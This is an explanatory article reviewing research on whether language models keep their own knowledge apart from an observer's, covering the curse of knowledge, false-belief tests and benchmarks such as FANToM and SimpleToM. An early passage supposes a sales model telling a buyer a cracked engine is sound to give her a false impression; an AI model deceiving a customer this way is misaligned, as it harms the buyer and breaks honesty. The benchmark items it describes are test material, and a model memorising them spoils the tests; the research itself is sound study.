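# Can language models keep what they know apart from what an observer knows?

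## What does it mean to keep one's own knowledge apart from someone else's?

A language model is a computer program that learns from a very large body of text to predict what comes next. People use these programs to answer questions, write messages and act on their behalf, and the model often has information that the person it is talking to lacks. Suppose a garage uses a model to answer enquiries about a second-hand van advertised at £7,500. The owner has told the model in a private note that he needs the space and will accept £6,000. Priya, a buyer who writes in, has read the advertisement but not the note. To serve the owner, the model has to act on the note, for example by not turning down £6,200, while still treating Priya as someone who doesn't know he would accept £6,000.

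Economists call this an information asymmetry, where one party has information that another lacks. Priya is the observer, the party whose knowledge the model must track. In other cases the observer is a reader, or someone who checks the model's work. To deal with Priya properly, the model needs perspective-taking, which means working out how a situation looks to someone with different information. Perspective-taking draws on theory of mind, the ability to work out what others know, believe and want, and to predict their behaviour from it.

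Keeping quiet about a lowest price is ordinary bargaining. But suppose the note also mentions a cracked cylinder head, and the model tells Priya that the engine is sound. The model has now given her a false impression, which it can maintain only if it keeps track of what she believes and doesn't reveal what it knows. A model that can't keep its own knowledge apart from hers would be bad at lying, but also bad at teaching and at keeping legitimate secrets, so the same weakness protects people in some settings and harms them in others.

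### The curse of knowledge

Researchers studied this weakness in people long before language models existed. They call it the curse of knowledge, the tendency to judge or speak for less informed people as if they shared one's own knowledge. Economic theory had mostly assumed that people don't have this weakness. For example, it assumed that a seller who knows the true state of a car can work out exactly what an uninformed buyer would think of it. *The Curse of Knowledge in Economic Settings* (Camerer, Loewenstein and Weber, 1989) tested that assumption.

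They gave 51 business students reports on eight real companies, with earnings up to 1979, and asked them to predict each company's earnings per share for 1980. Other students then read the same reports with the actual 1980 figure filled in, and had to estimate what the first group had predicted. The correct method is to ignore the extra figure. Write X for the 1980 earnings, I₀ for the report alone, I₁ for the report plus the true figure, and E(X | I₀) for the forecast that someone makes from the report alone. A person who holds I₁ and wants to predict that forecast should arrive at E(X | I₀). Camerer and colleagues modelled what people do instead as a mixture:

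E[E(X | I₀) | I₁] = w · E(X | I₁) + (1 − w) · E(X | I₀)

The weight w measures the curse of knowledge. An informed person with w = 0 sets the extra knowledge aside completely, and one with w = 1 acts as if everybody had it. If uninformed students predict $2.00 and the true figure is $3.00, an informed person who thinks they predicted $2.40 has a w of 0.4.

Informed students' estimates of the first group's predictions were biased towards the actual 1980 figures. The bias persisted even though students earned a dollar for each estimate within 10% of the first group's average prediction. Students who were also told that average after every guess did no better. Students who had not seen the 1980 figures showed no such bias, so it came from knowing the figures. The bias fell only when informed students traded an asset that paid out the first group's average prediction. Trading cut it by about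 half, partly because the less biased traders were a little more active, but the reduction was statistically significant for only three of the eight companies.

Camerer and colleagues also pointed to bargaining experiments in which one side knows how much money is on the table and the other does not. The informed side should make the same offer whatever the sum, but in practice it offers more when the sum is larger. In the van case this would look like counter-offers that drift towards £6,000 without anyone mentioning the figure. The informed side loses money because of the curse, and some of that money goes to the uninformed side.

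### False beliefs

Priya only lacks a fact. A harder case is a false belief, which a person usually holds because they missed an event. *Beliefs about beliefs* (Wimmer and Perner, 1983) introduced the standard test. In the usual telling, a boy called Maxi puts his chocolate in a cupboard and leaves, and his mother moves it to a drawer while he is away. Children are then asked where Maxi will look when he comes back. They know the chocolate is in the drawer, but they have to answer based on what Maxi believes. None of the three- to four-year-olds answered correctly for both of two such stories, compared with 57% of the four- to six-year-olds and 86% of the six- to nine-year-olds.

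If Maxi's belief were true, a child could predict where he would search from where the chocolate is, without considering what he believes. The test therefore needs a false belief (Bloom and German, 2000).

Wimmer and Perner then extended the story to deception. Maxi now wants to mislead a rival about the chocolate, or to help a friend find it. Of the children who had answered the first question correctly, 85% also said that he would send the rival to the drawer and the friend to the cupboard. Since the chocolate is really in the drawer, Maxi's lie would lead his rival to it. A child can predict that only by reasoning throughout from what Maxi believes.

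Many later studies use a variant with two characters, Sally and Anne. Sally leaves an object in one place, Anne moves it while Sally is out, and the child is asked where Sally will look. High-functioning children with autism often fail such tasks, while children with Down syndrome of the same mental age often pass, so psychologists have used the test to study autism. *Meta-Analysis of Theory-of-Mind Development* (Wellman, Cross and Watson, 2001) pooled 178 separate studies of false belief. Up to about 41 months, children do worse than chance because they name the place where they know the object is. From about 48 months, they do better than chance. Early and late studies gave nearly identical results, and children were just as bad at recalling their own earlier false beliefs as at attributing one to someone else. Telling children that someone moved the object as a trick helped at every age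 (at 44 months it would raise a 50% score to about 66%) but did not change how performance improved with age.

Psychologists disagree about why young children fail false-belief tests. Wellman and colleagues think the children have not yet grasped what a belief is. Birch and Bloom (2003), in *Children Are Cursed*, attribute at least part of the failure to the curse of knowledge. In their experiment, three- to five-year-olds misjudged what another person knew only when they themselves knew more than that person, and the younger children did so more. Ghrear, Baimel and colleagues (2021) similarly argue that individual differences on the classic tasks may partly reflect how well people overcome the curse. The same question arises for machines, since a model can fail a false-belief test either because it has no concept of belief or because its own knowledge overrides that concept.

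Adults pass these tests, so detecting their bias takes a finer measure. In *The curse of knowledge in reasoning about false beliefs*, Birch and Bloom (2007) told adults about Vicki, who puts her violin in a blue container and leaves. Her sister moves the violin to another container and rearranges them, putting a red one where the blue one was. Participants estimated the percentage chance that Vicki would look first in each container. Those who had learned that the violin was in the red container gave red 34%, compared with 23% from those who had learned only that it was in "another container". People who knew that the violin was in a purple container, where Vicki had no reason to look, showed no significant bias. Birch and Bloom concluded that knowledge biases adults' judgment when they have a plausible reason for the biased answer.

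Ryskin and Brown-Schmidt (2014), in *Do Adults Show a Curse of Knowledge in False-Belief Reasoning?*, repeated that experiment seven times and found a smaller effect. They tested 3,074 people in total, compared with about 50 per condition in the original. The gap between the two groups was 0.47 standard deviations in the original and 0.20 in the pooled replications. A study of the original size would detect a gap that small only about 17% of the time. In two of the seven experiments, people who knew that the violin was in the purple container also rated red higher than the ignorant group did, which knowledge of the purple container cannot explain. Ryskin and Brown-Schmidt concluded that the effect is real but probably too small to matter much in everyday life. Their finding concerns only the violin task, so it does not affect the much older evidence from earnings forecasts.

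### The director task

In both lines of work, someone asks the participant directly what another person thinks, which rarely happens in conversation. Coburn, Bernstein and Begeer (2014) describe a communication game that is closer to conversation. Two people face a four-by-four array of slots that hold objects. One, the director, tells the other which object to move. The listener can see into some slots that the director can't. Suppose the director asks for the small candle, and the listener sees three candles, the smallest in a slot hidden from the director. The director can only mean the smaller of the two candles that both people can see.

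Keysar, Barr and colleagues (2000), in *Taking Perspective in Conversation*, tracked listeners' eyes during instructions of this kind. The eye movements showed that listeners considered objects the speaker could not see and then had to correct themselves. Adults also reach for the hidden object by mistake. Keysar, Lin and Barr (2003), in *Limits on theory of mind use in adults*, concluded that adults have a sophisticated theory of mind but do not reliably use it to interpret what others do.

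Critics doubt that the game measures theory of mind, and Rubio-Fernández (2017) disputes that it reliably tests how people use theory of mind in communication. When other experimenters replaced the director with a camera, performance stayed the same, which suggests that participants may simply learn which slots to ignore. However, adults in a further experiment made more errors when they had to follow the speaker's perspective than when they followed an arbitrary rule, which is hard to explain if perspective plays no part. The safest conclusion is that a person can know that a speaker cannot see an object and still think the speaker means it.

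### What differs for a language model

A model's knowledge can be in its weights, its context or, for some models, its written reasoning. The weights are the numbers that training adjusts, and they store what the model picked up from its training text, such as what a van of this age usually sells for. The context is the text the model has been given and has produced so far, including the advertisement, the private note and Priya's messages. Developers train reasoning models, usually by reinforcement learning (rewarding good results), to write out intermediate thinking before they answer. That reasoning also becomes part of the context. Priya may never see it, and it may mention £6,000 several times before the reply to her begins.

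The model draws on the whole context when it produces each word. Developers mark which passages come from the owner and which from the customer, and they train models to treat the two differently, but the note is still as available as Priya's own question while the model writes to her. A human salesman remembers reading the note alone in the back office, whereas the model has to infer who has read what from the wording and order of the text. In terms of the director task, every slot in the array is open to the model.

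Models are easier to study than people because an experimenter can delete the note and run the same model again, though deleting something from the weights is much harder. Nobody can make a student forget the 1980 earnings, so Camerer and colleagues needed separate groups and had to assume that the groups were alike. If the model expects Priya to open at £6,900 without the note and at £6,400 with it, the note has moved the forecast a little over half of the way to £6,000, so w is about 0.56.

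Researchers have also given models the Sally-Anne story itself. Hu, Sosa and Ullman (2025) warn in *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models* that a correct answer shows only that a model gives the answers people give, not that it reaches them by the kind of computation people use. They give the example of a robot programmed to touch its forehead whenever it detects a red dot, which would pass the mirror test for self-recognition without recognising itself.

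### Three abilities that can fail separately

The van sale requires three abilities: inferring what Priya doesn't know, using that inference in predictions and choices, and keeping the hidden fact out of what she reads.

Inference fails if the model treats Priya as knowing about the £6,000 because the note is in the same context as her messages. Its behaviour may still look fine. An instruction never to mention the figure can keep it out of the replies, and the model can use general knowledge of how people haggle to predict that her first offer will be a little under the listed price. As Bloom and German argue, a correct prediction need not involve any thought about what the other person believes.

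A model can correctly infer what someone knows and still fail to use that inference. The owner asks whether Priya knows his lowest price, and the model correctly answers no. He then asks what she will offer, and it predicts £6,000. The forecast goes to the owner, so Priya learns nothing from it, but he prepares for the wrong negotiation. Hu and colleagues cite work in which two earlier models showed this pattern, tracking characters' beliefs but struggling to turn them into actions.

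Concealment can fail even when the other two succeed. The model infers that Priya doesn't know about the £6,000, expects her to open at about £7,000, and then writes to her that it has orders not to discuss the £6,000. This is a leak, meaning any trace, in a model's words or choices, of information that the relevant character should not have or that the model was meant to hide. As an example of a leak through choices, a garage that refuses £5,950 and accepts £6,000 within a minute reveals its limit to a patient buyer. Any use of private information discloses something in this way, so good concealment also requires estimating what the observer could work out from the model's conduct.

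### Bystander, voice and party

How much each ability matters depends on the model's role. The model may be a bystander to a story, as when the owner describes the whole situation and asks what Priya will offer. The owner already knows everything, so the model has no secret to keep, and the only mistake it can make is to misjudge what is in Priya's mind. The Sally-Anne task puts children and models in this position, and the story includes who was in the room, which helps them.

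The model may instead play a character. Suppose the owner wants to practise and asks it to play Priya, with the note still in the context. Everything it says as Priya must then be based on what she knows. If she opens at exactly £6,000, the owner gets no practice, even though she reveals nothing that he did not write himself.

The model can also be a party to the conversation, talking to the real Priya. Nobody tells it who has seen what or asks it what she believes. It has to keep track of that while doing something else, such as arranging a viewing, and everything it writes goes directly to her, the observer. The director task is the nearest human equivalent. A model can also hold two positions at once. If the garage has it sign its messages as "Sam from sales", it is speaking for a character while talking to a customer.

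A party to a conversation can also make mistakes when there is no secret to keep. The model might tell Priya that Friday suits "for the reason given above", when the reason is in the note. If a human salesman said this, she would probably ask what he meant. *Cross-Disciplinary Taxonomy and Modeling of Misunderstanding Generation, Amplification, and Detection* (Abbaschian, 2026) reviews research that found people are less likely to ask for such clarification when they know they are talking to an artificial agent. The model may therefore get no sign that she did not follow.

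## How well do models track who knows what in a conversation?

Conversations, unlike Sally-Anne stories, rarely state who is present. People join and leave, and what each person knows depends on which subjects came up while they were there. *FANTOM* (Kim, Sclar and colleagues, 2023) is a benchmark (a fixed set of test questions with agreed answers) built from conversations like this.

### How FANToM works

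FANToM tests models on 256 conversations of small talk about subjects such as pets and retirement. InstructGPT, an earlier language model, wrote them, and human annotators checked them. Each starts with two or three people. One of them leaves, perhaps for a coffee, and the others carry on talking. When that person comes back, or somebody new joins, the others know things that the person arriving doesn't. The model being tested reads the transcript as a bystander and answers questions about what the participants know.

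In one conversation, Kailey steps out for coffee, and while she is away Linda tells David and Sally about her new dog, a golden retriever. Nobody mentions the breed again after Kailey returns. Kim and colleagues start from a factual question, "What is the breed of Linda's dog?", and use it to write six questions about what people know.

| Question type | What the model has to answer | Correct answer |
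|---|---|---|
| Belief, in its own words | What breed would Kailey think Linda's dog is? | She doesn't know |
| Belief, two options | The same question, with a choice between "golden retriever" and "does not know the breed" | Does not know the breed |
| Answerability, list | Who knows the correct answer to the factual question? | Linda, David, Sally |
| Answerability, yes or no | Does Kailey know the correct answer? (Then the same for each other person) | No for Kailey, yes for the rest |
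| Access, list | Linda has a golden retriever. Who knows this? | Linda, David, Sally |
| Access, yes or no | Does Kailey know this? (Then the same for each other person) | No for Kailey, yes for the rest |

The answerability questions require the model to find the breed in the transcript and then work out who heard it. The access questions supply the breed, so the model only has to do the second step.

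In some conversations, the absent person forms a false belief instead of just missing information. For example, while Gina is away, Anna explains that she gets through hard workouts by reminding herself why she wanted to get fit. Gina returns and hears only that Anna likes energetic songs when she exercises. A model asked what Gina thinks motivates Anna should answer that it is the songs.

Kim and colleagues made the wrong belief answers share more words with the transcript than the right ones do, to keep models from succeeding by simple word-matching. For instance, the conversation about Linda's dog contains "golden retriever", from the wrong answer, but not "does not know the breed", from the right one.

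Kim and colleagues' strictest comparison with people is a score called "All", which counts a scenario as solved only if the model answers every question about it correctly. The score leaves out the belief question that models answer in their own words, which the human volunteers did not answer. The questions all depend on one fact, that Kailey was out when Linda described the dog. A model that picks "does not know the breed" for Kailey but then lists her among the people who could name it is inconsistent about who was present. Kim and colleagues call this kind of partial success illusory theory of mind. Scattered mistakes also lower the score sharply. A model that got each of five questions right 90% of the time, with independent errors, would solve only 59% of scenarios.

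Eleven student volunteers answered 32 sets of questions between them. They got 93.8% of the two-option belief questions right, 90.6% of each kind of list question, and 87.5% on "All". If their errors had been independent, the "All" score would have been about 77%, so the students tended to go wrong on the same scenarios. We would expect this if people form a single picture of who was in the room and answer every question from it.

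### From GPT-4 to GPT-5.5

OpenAI's GPT-4 scored 12.3% on "All" in 2023, the best result among thirteen models without special prompting or extra training. It chose the right belief from two options 73.3% of the time, but correctly listed who could answer the factual question only 37.8% of the time. This gap is odd because working out what someone believes about a fact requires knowing whether they heard it. GPT-4 scored 12.3% when given only the relevant part of each conversation, and 4.5% when given the full conversation.

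InstructGPT answered 17.7% of the two-option questions correctly, where guessing would give 50%. It usually credited the absent person with the full facts, the same kind of mistake young children make on false-belief tests. But the wrong options share more words with the transcript, so we can't tell from this result whether the model was projecting its own knowledge or just picking the more familiar wording.

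In 2026 an individual researcher reran a sample of FANToM on newer models. GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4 Pro all scored above 60% on "All", with GPT-5.5 at 67.4%. The models did much better on multiple-choice belief questions than on listing who knew what, and on the lists they were still clearly behind the students.

The results from the two years are not strictly comparable. The rerun used 174 of the benchmark's 870 sets of questions, chosen to keep the original mix of difficulty and length. In 2023 Kim and colleagues graded answers with rules that searched for words such as "yes" or "knows", and with a numerical measure of how close a free answer was to each official one. The rerun used a small language model as the grader, which can recognise a correct answer in unusual wording but can also make mistakes. GPT-4 scored 12.3% without being told to reason first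 and 26.6% when Kim and colleagues asked it to think step by step. The second score is a fairer baseline if the newer models reasoned before they answered. The questions had also been public for about three years, so the newer models may have been trained on some of them.

The human figure is uncertain too. With only 32 sets, sampling error alone means the true score could be anywhere from about 72% to 95%, and the rerun compared the new models with the old students' scores instead of testing people again. The rise since 2023 is probably too large to be explained by a different sample and grader, but exposure to the test during training is harder to rule out. In both years, the model was a bystander answering direct questions, so the scores don't measure how well it would do as a participant in the conversation.

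### What the newer models get wrong

One kind of error is to assume that someone who joins a conversation late knows what was said earlier, which is an example of the curse of knowledge. In one case, Josue tells a group how volunteering in a remote village in Ecuador changed his priorities. Nathaniel arrives afterwards and describes a life-changing experience of his own. Claude Opus 4.8 treated Nathaniel as though he knew Josue's story, apparently because Josue had told it to the group.

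GPT-5.5 made the opposite error of requiring explicit proof that somebody knew something. In one conversation, Cheyenne, Jada and Cash are talking about support networks when Tatianna joins and explains how she has used her own difficulties to help others. Jada replies, in front of Cash, that this is turning a challenge into an opportunity. GPT-5.5 still left this out of its account of what Cash believed, because nobody had said outright that he believed it. This error lowers models' scores most on the list questions, where they tend to leave out people who do know.

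Kim and colleagues saw a similar trade-off in 2023. Models that answered directly listed too many people as knowing the information. With step-by-step reasoning, they listed fewer unaware people, but most of them left out more aware ones. So a model can overcorrect for the curse of knowledge. At the garage, a model like Opus might write to a mechanic who has just joined an email thread as if he had read the earlier messages, while one that overcorrects would repeat things he had already seen.

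Some of the remaining errors may be mistakes in the benchmark. In one conversation, Collin describes his family's New Year's Eve tradition to Elena, who then leaves. Nina comes in and says she is back, and Collin greets her as Elena. The official answer is that Collin thinks Nina doesn't know about the tradition, because she wasn't there when he described it. A model answered that Collin thinks she does know, since he seems to have mistaken her for Elena, which is at least as good an answer.

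The mix-up may come from how Kim and colleagues generated the conversations. For each arrival, they told InstructGPT that the person "comes back after leaving", which could easily lead it to have a newcomer announce a return. Annotators found errors in about 8.6% of the question sets. Kim and colleagues removed those sets, but some faulty ones evidently got through. The remaining sets would have to be rechecked to find out how far below 100% a perfect reader would score.

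### Changing the story slightly

A model can also give right answers for the wrong reasons. In early 2023, Michal Kosinski reported that GPT-3.5 solved false-belief stories about as well as nine-year-old children. Ullman (2023), in *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks*, changed two of those stories so that the character no longer held a false belief.

In the first story, Sam finds a bag of popcorn labeled "chocolate" and can't see inside. Ullman gave GPT-3.5 the story followed by the unfinished sentence "She believes that the bag is full of" and recorded the probability the model gave each ending. It gave "chocolate" 99%, which is correct. It still gave "chocolate" 95% when he changed the bag to transparent plastic, 98% when Sam could not read, and 97% when Sam believed a friend who had told her that the bag held popcorn and that she should ignore the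 label. Even when Sam had filled the bag and written the label herself, the model gave "chocolate" 87%.

The second story follows the Sally-Anne pattern. John puts a cat in a basket and leaves, and Mark moves it to a box. GPT-3.5 correctly predicted that John would think the cat was in the basket. It wrongly made the same prediction when the containers were transparent, when the cat sat on them instead of in them, and when Mark had phoned John to tell him about the move. When asked where Mark thought the cat was, it assigned a 99% probability to the basket, although Mark had moved the cat to the box.

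The results were also sensitive to details unrelated to anyone's beliefs. When Ullman instead asked GPT-3.5 to complete "She loves eating" in the transparent bag scenario, it favoured popcorn. An earlier version of his paper had reported chocolate for this prompt too, and he traced the difference to an accidental extra space in the prompt.

Ullman argued that failures like these should count for more than a high average. A machine that answers a hundred small multiplications correctly and then fails completely on 213 × 261 has probably memorised answers, because a real method of multiplication would carry over to larger numbers. The comparison is strong for the person who moved the cat, because the altered story is no harder than the original. It is weaker for the transparent bag, because a model could understand belief well and still misjudge what people can see.

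Pi, Vadaparty and Bergen (2024) tested that possibility in *Dissecting the Ullman Variations with a SCALPEL* by changing the transparent-container story a little at a time. Their results suggest that models often fail because they don't infer that someone who sees a transparent container will recognise what is in it. That mistake would be just as damaging to a model's handling of Priya, but it would need a different remedy.

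Three years later, newer models solve most of the altered stories. *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks* (de Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn, 2026) tested GPT-5, a Claude model, DeepSeek's R1 and xAI's Grok-3-mini on new stories based on Ullman's principles, since models might have seen his in training. All four did well on the stories about labels and the one with the phone call. The Claude model, R1 and Grok-3-mini scored zero on two versions of the moved-object story, one with transparent containers and one where the object sits on top of the containers. GPT-5 scored half marks on the first and zero on the second.

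In the second of these stories, Adu leaves a flower on a chest, and Lin moves it onto a suitcase while he is out. In its reasoning summary, Claude identified "a classic false belief task" and concluded that Adu would look on the chest. This looks like a shortcut learned from many similar stories. De Haan and colleagues think instead that the alteration is obvious only to someone who can picture the room, where a flower on a suitcase is in plain view. Their test can't show which explanation is right, because it had only one story for each alteration and two questions about each story.

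Hu and colleagues say researchers have long disagreed over such results because matching people's answers is different from reaching them the way people do. Studies that credit models with theory of mind mostly measure answers, while studies that deny it use altered stories to test how models reach them, so both can be right. Hu and colleagues add that altered stories can test other abilities too, so a failure may reflect general reasoning more than difficulty with beliefs. Developers may also train models on published test items, which raises scores without changing how the models work. Ullman expected this and apologised in a footnote for probably spoiling his own test for later researchers.

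He also thinks a model could pass every variation and still lack theory of mind, because people judge minds partly by the process behind the behaviour. De Haan and colleagues set this question aside and treat a model that acts as if it has a skill as having that skill. Someone who wants to know whether a model will keep track of Priya's beliefs can mostly do the same, but the process still matters for predicting what the model will do in untested situations.

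### Bookkeeping or belief?

In *Algorithmic Primitives of Theory of Mind Benchmarks*, Yi, Zhu and colleagues (2026) removed parts of the task to find where models go wrong. A model might misread the events in a story, read each one correctly but lose track as they accumulate, or keep an accurate record but misjudge what a person with partial information believes.

In their system, a language model first translates the text into a formal list of events, such as someone opening a cupboard or telling the others something. An ordinary computer program then goes through the list using fixed rules, skipping any event that could not have happened, such as a person opening a container in a room they aren't in. For each remaining event, it updates a record of where everybody is and what each person has seen and heard. Finally, the language model answers the question, given this record.

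Yi and colleagues ran the system on the benchmarks FANToM, MMToM-QA and MuMa-ToM, using GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. The questions in MMToM-QA are about what one person in a house believes or wants, and those in MuMa-ToM involve several people who act and talk. The figures are percentages of questions answered correctly.

| What GPT-4o had to work with | MMToM-QA | MuMa-ToM | FANToM |
|---|---|---|---|
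| The text alone, reasoning step by step | 61.4 | 41.8 | 45.3 |
| A formal list of events | 77.4 | 79.6 | 74.7 |
| The events plus the program's record | 88.3 | 88.8 | 80.0 |

Elsewhere Yi and colleagues report 78.5% for the full system with GPT-4o on FANToM, so the last figure is a little uncertain. The gains are large either way, and the list of events alone produces most of them.

Yi and colleagues then examined 40 of the questions that the full system still got wrong, 20 from each of the other two benchmarks. In 13 cases the record was wrong or incomplete. In the other 27 the record was right, but the model reasoned badly from it. For example, Karen opens a microwave with a bag of chips inside and closes it again, and the model concludes that she was looking for chips. Since the system failed on only about 12% of questions, Yi and colleagues estimate that it got roughly 8% of all questions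 wrong through bad reasoning about beliefs and goals. They conclude that models lose marks on these benchmarks mainly because of poor record-keeping.

For FANToM, that conclusion depends on what counts as bookkeeping. The program records what each person has heard, and the questions test exactly that, such as whether Kailey heard about the dog. The program therefore does much of the perspective-taking for the model. The result does show that GPT-4o could often use an account of who knew what when it had one, but was much worse at building that account from the raw conversation, which a model talking to Priya has to do unaided.

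Yi and colleagues compare their 80.0% with a human score of 87.5% and describe both as averages over individual questions, but the 87.5% is the students' "All" score. The students averaged between 90.6% and 93.8% on single questions. The remaining gap on FANToM is therefore wider than it appears, and Yi and colleagues did not examine individual failures to find its cause.

The newest model in that study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, whose FANToM score rose from 40.5% to 79.3% with the full system. GPT-5.5 and the other models in the 2026 rerun are newer and may already do more of this record-keeping in their own reasoning. If so, a verified record would help them less, and a larger share of their remaining errors would be about beliefs. Neither study covers models released in the second half of 2026.

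## Do models use what they know about another person's ignorance?

FANToM tests models with direct questions about what somebody knows. In everyday use, a model more often has to predict what a person will do, judge whether they behaved sensibly, or speak for them, without being told that the person is missing a fact. A model can answer the direct questions correctly and still get all of these tasks wrong.

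### Mary and the mouldy crisps

Gu, Tafjord and colleagues (2024), in *SimpleToM*, built a benchmark of 1,147 two-sentence stories to test whether models use what they know about another person's ignorance. In one, a can of Pringles has mouldy crisps in it, and Mary picks up the can in the supermarket and walks to the cashier. The story doesn't mention what Mary sees or thinks, so a reader has to infer from ordinary knowledge of sealed cans that she is unaware of the mould. Gu and colleagues ask whether Mary is likely to be aware of it, and whether she will pay for the crisps or report them. Then they state that she paid and ask whether that was reasonable. Each question has two possible answers, so guessing would score 50%.

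Gu and colleagues had language models generate 3,600 candidate stories from ten kinds of situation, including second-hand goods with hidden flaws, and kept only those that three human annotators all judged valid on every point. They tested 21 models, up to GPT-5 (released in August 2025). The table gives the percentage of correct answers for six of them.

| Model | Is she aware? | What will she do? | Was it reasonable? |
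|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 95.6 | 49.5 | 15.3 |
| Llama-3.1-405B | 97.8 | 58.2 | 10.0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 97.9 | 67.0 | 24.9 |
| GPT-5 | 98.5 | 64.4 | 40.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 97.3 | 73.8 | 65.8 |
| o1-preview | 95.6 | 84.1 | 59.5 |

All six models almost always recognise that the character doesn't know, but GPT-4o does no better than chance at predicting what she will do. On the last question, whether her behaviour is reasonable, it scores too far below chance for random errors to explain. It usually calls it unreasonable for Mary to buy the crisps, although it answers elsewhere that she couldn't have known about the mould. It seems to judge the purchase by the state of the crisps.

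In another story, Emily has a venomous snake hidden in her toolbox, and a neighbour sees her carrying the toolbox towards the community garden. GPT-4o predicted that the neighbour would keep a safe distance and alert animal control, but the correct answer was that he would offer to help carry the box. When asked to think step by step, GPT-4o gave the same wrong answer. Its reasoning described what the neighbour would do "upon knowing or suspecting" that there was a snake, without explaining how he could know.

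Gu and colleagues also tried adding the first question and the model's own answer to the prompt before asking the others. With this reminder, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score rose from 67.0% to 96.9% for predicting behaviour and from 24.9% to 84.1% for judging it. So the model already had the information it needed but mostly didn't use it. However, the reminder is also a strong hint that awareness matters, and it helped some models less. GPT-4o reached 82.8% on behaviour but only 42.2% on judgment, and Llama-3.1-405B reached 89.5% and 25.8%.

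Saxena, Janzen and Maaß (2026), in *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs*, looked for the cause of this gap in three smaller models with 7 to 20 billion weights. Llama-3.1-8B recognised what characters knew 99.4% of the time but predicted their behaviour correctly 28.9% of the time. Its behaviour predictions were correct 63.2% of the time with a reminder, and 66.0% of the time when it was shown a solved question from the same group of stories. But the solved question also lowered its score on judgments from 26.2% to 14.0%. If the example had taught the model to consult the character's knowledge, both scores should have risen.

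The size of the gap also depends on how researchers run the test. Gu and colleagues found that the same small Llama model scored 88.1% on awareness, 38.5% on behaviour and 54.6% on judgment. Saxena and colleagues counted whichever answer the model gave the higher probability as its choice, and such differences in procedure may explain why their figures are so far from Gu and colleagues' figures.

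### Speaking as someone who doesn't know

In SimpleToM the model is a bystander, but *The Curse of Knowledge in Role-Playing Language Models* (Zhang, 2026) tests models that have to play a character. Games and simulations often keep a record of who is present, who can hear whom and which languages each character speaks, and pass it to a model that speaks as one character at a time. The model therefore reads things its character can't perceive. The garage owner's practice session with a model playing Priya has the same problem.

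Zhang wrote 480 short scenes, each with a twin that changes only the hidden fact. In one scene, Mira Sen's teammate Alex says that the glove is in the church. The scene's record marks this remark as inaudible to Mira. In the twin, Alex says that the broom is in the stairwell. A companion then asks Mira what information she got about the item and its location. Qwen3.5-9B, playing Mira, replied that she had heard Alex mention the glove in the church or, in the twin, the broom in the stairwell. When asked separately whether Mira had heard the remark, the model correctly answered no.

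The twin is there to measure guessing. A character who knows nothing might still suggest looking in the church, and this would be right by luck. Zhang's score subtracts such guesses:

net use = (share of replies that name the scene's own object or place) − (share that name the twin's)

Net use is the percentage of replies that name the scene's own fact minus the percentage that name the twin's, so 80% and 5% give 75 percentage points. A guess of "church" raises the score in one version and lowers it in the other, so guesses cancel out across the pair. When Zhang replaced the hidden speech with meaningless noise, only 0.3% of replies named the right fact by chance.

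The first study used 11 open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights for others to run. In some scenes, the character overhears Chinese, Japanese or Spanish, and that language is missing from the record's list of languages the character knows. Net use was 66.7 pp in these scenes. In other scenes, the speech is in English but the record marks it as inaudible, and net use was 72.2 pp. Every model was above 45 pp in both kinds of scene.

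Zhang checked whether the models had misread the record by asking them, out of character, whether the character could hear and understand the speech. For the language scenes, ten of the 11 models answered correctly at least 87% of the time, while GLM-4.7-Flash answered in every scene that the character understood. In the language scenes that the model read correctly, net use was 68.4 pp, so misreading doesn't explain the leak. Misreading is harder to rule out for inaudible speech, because Phi-4 and Nemotron-3-Nano answered correctly only 34% and 54% of the time.

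Sometimes a single reply correctly says that the character doesn't understand a conversation and also leaks what was said in it. One character mentioned an envelope, added "I can't understand a word they're saying", and then said that it had something to do with the parking lot.

Models also use the secret when the companion doesn't ask for it. Net use was 81.7 pp when the companion asked what had been said, 52.7 pp when the companion asked only whether the character had caught it, and 50.1 pp when the companion asked what to do next. Adding a sentence that the character doesn't speak the language lowered net use by 32.7 pp, but six models stayed between 39 and 69 pp.

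### Hidden actions, private messages and searches

A second study covered other reasons a character might not know something. Zhang tested the same 11 models on 96 new scenes with invented characters, so the models couldn't draw on anything they had read about the characters. Net use was 74.7 pp for speech the character couldn't hear, 35.6 pp for speech in an unknown language, 60.6 pp for actions the character couldn't see and 72.0 pp for private messages between other people. Models differed a lot. For example, Mistral-Small-24B almost never used speech its character couldn't understand, but repeated unheard speech and private messages in most replies.

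Zhang also had four of the models choose which of two places a character would search. When the hidden fact changed from the second place to the first, the share of characters who chose the first rose by between 49 and 63 percentage points, depending on how the fact was hidden. The models' knowledge leaked into the characters' choices. In a stealth game, a leak like this would send a guard who had heard nothing straight to the player's hiding place.

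### Which models keep the boundary, and when

Zhang ran six proprietary models on the main conditions of the first study. Five of them rarely leaked. GPT-6 Sol, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Grok 4.7 never exceeded 1 pp, Claude Opus 5.5 reached at most 5.4 pp and Gemini 3.1 Pro at most 9.0 pp. They still passed on the fact in about 99% of replies when the character could hear and understand it, so their low leakage didn't come from refusing to talk. Claude Sonnet 5.5 did worse, at 26.0 pp when the record only listed the character's languages and 35.8 pp when a flag explicitly marked the character as not having understood.

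The models don't divide simply by size. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a large open-weight model, scored 71.2 pp for speech its character couldn't understand and 78.3 pp for unheard speech.

Some models keep what they know apart from what a character knows only in certain prompt formats. Gemma-4-31B and Qwen3.8-27B leaked speech the character had not heard at 51 and 60 pp with the first study's prompts, but at 4 and 9 pp with the second's. Zhang started from the second study's prompts and replaced one feature at a time with its counterpart from the first. Changing only the layout of the scene record raised Gemma-4-31B's leakage from 0 to 62 pp. The layout mattered little for Qwen3.8-27B, but changing only the character description raised its leakage from 9 to 68 pp. Both effects recurred in 96 new scenes, where Gemma-4-31B's leakage rose from 0 to 96 pp.

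Changing all four features together (the general instructions, the character description, the layout and the question) also affected two proprietary models. Claude Sonnet 5.5's leakage rose from almost nothing with the second study's prompts to 13 pp, and Gemini 3.1 Pro's rose from zero to 21 pp. None of the remaining four exceeded 1 pp. The character had no more reason to know the secret in one format than in the other. For the two affected models, a good score in one test is therefore weak evidence of how they would behave in a game or company system that arranges its records differently.

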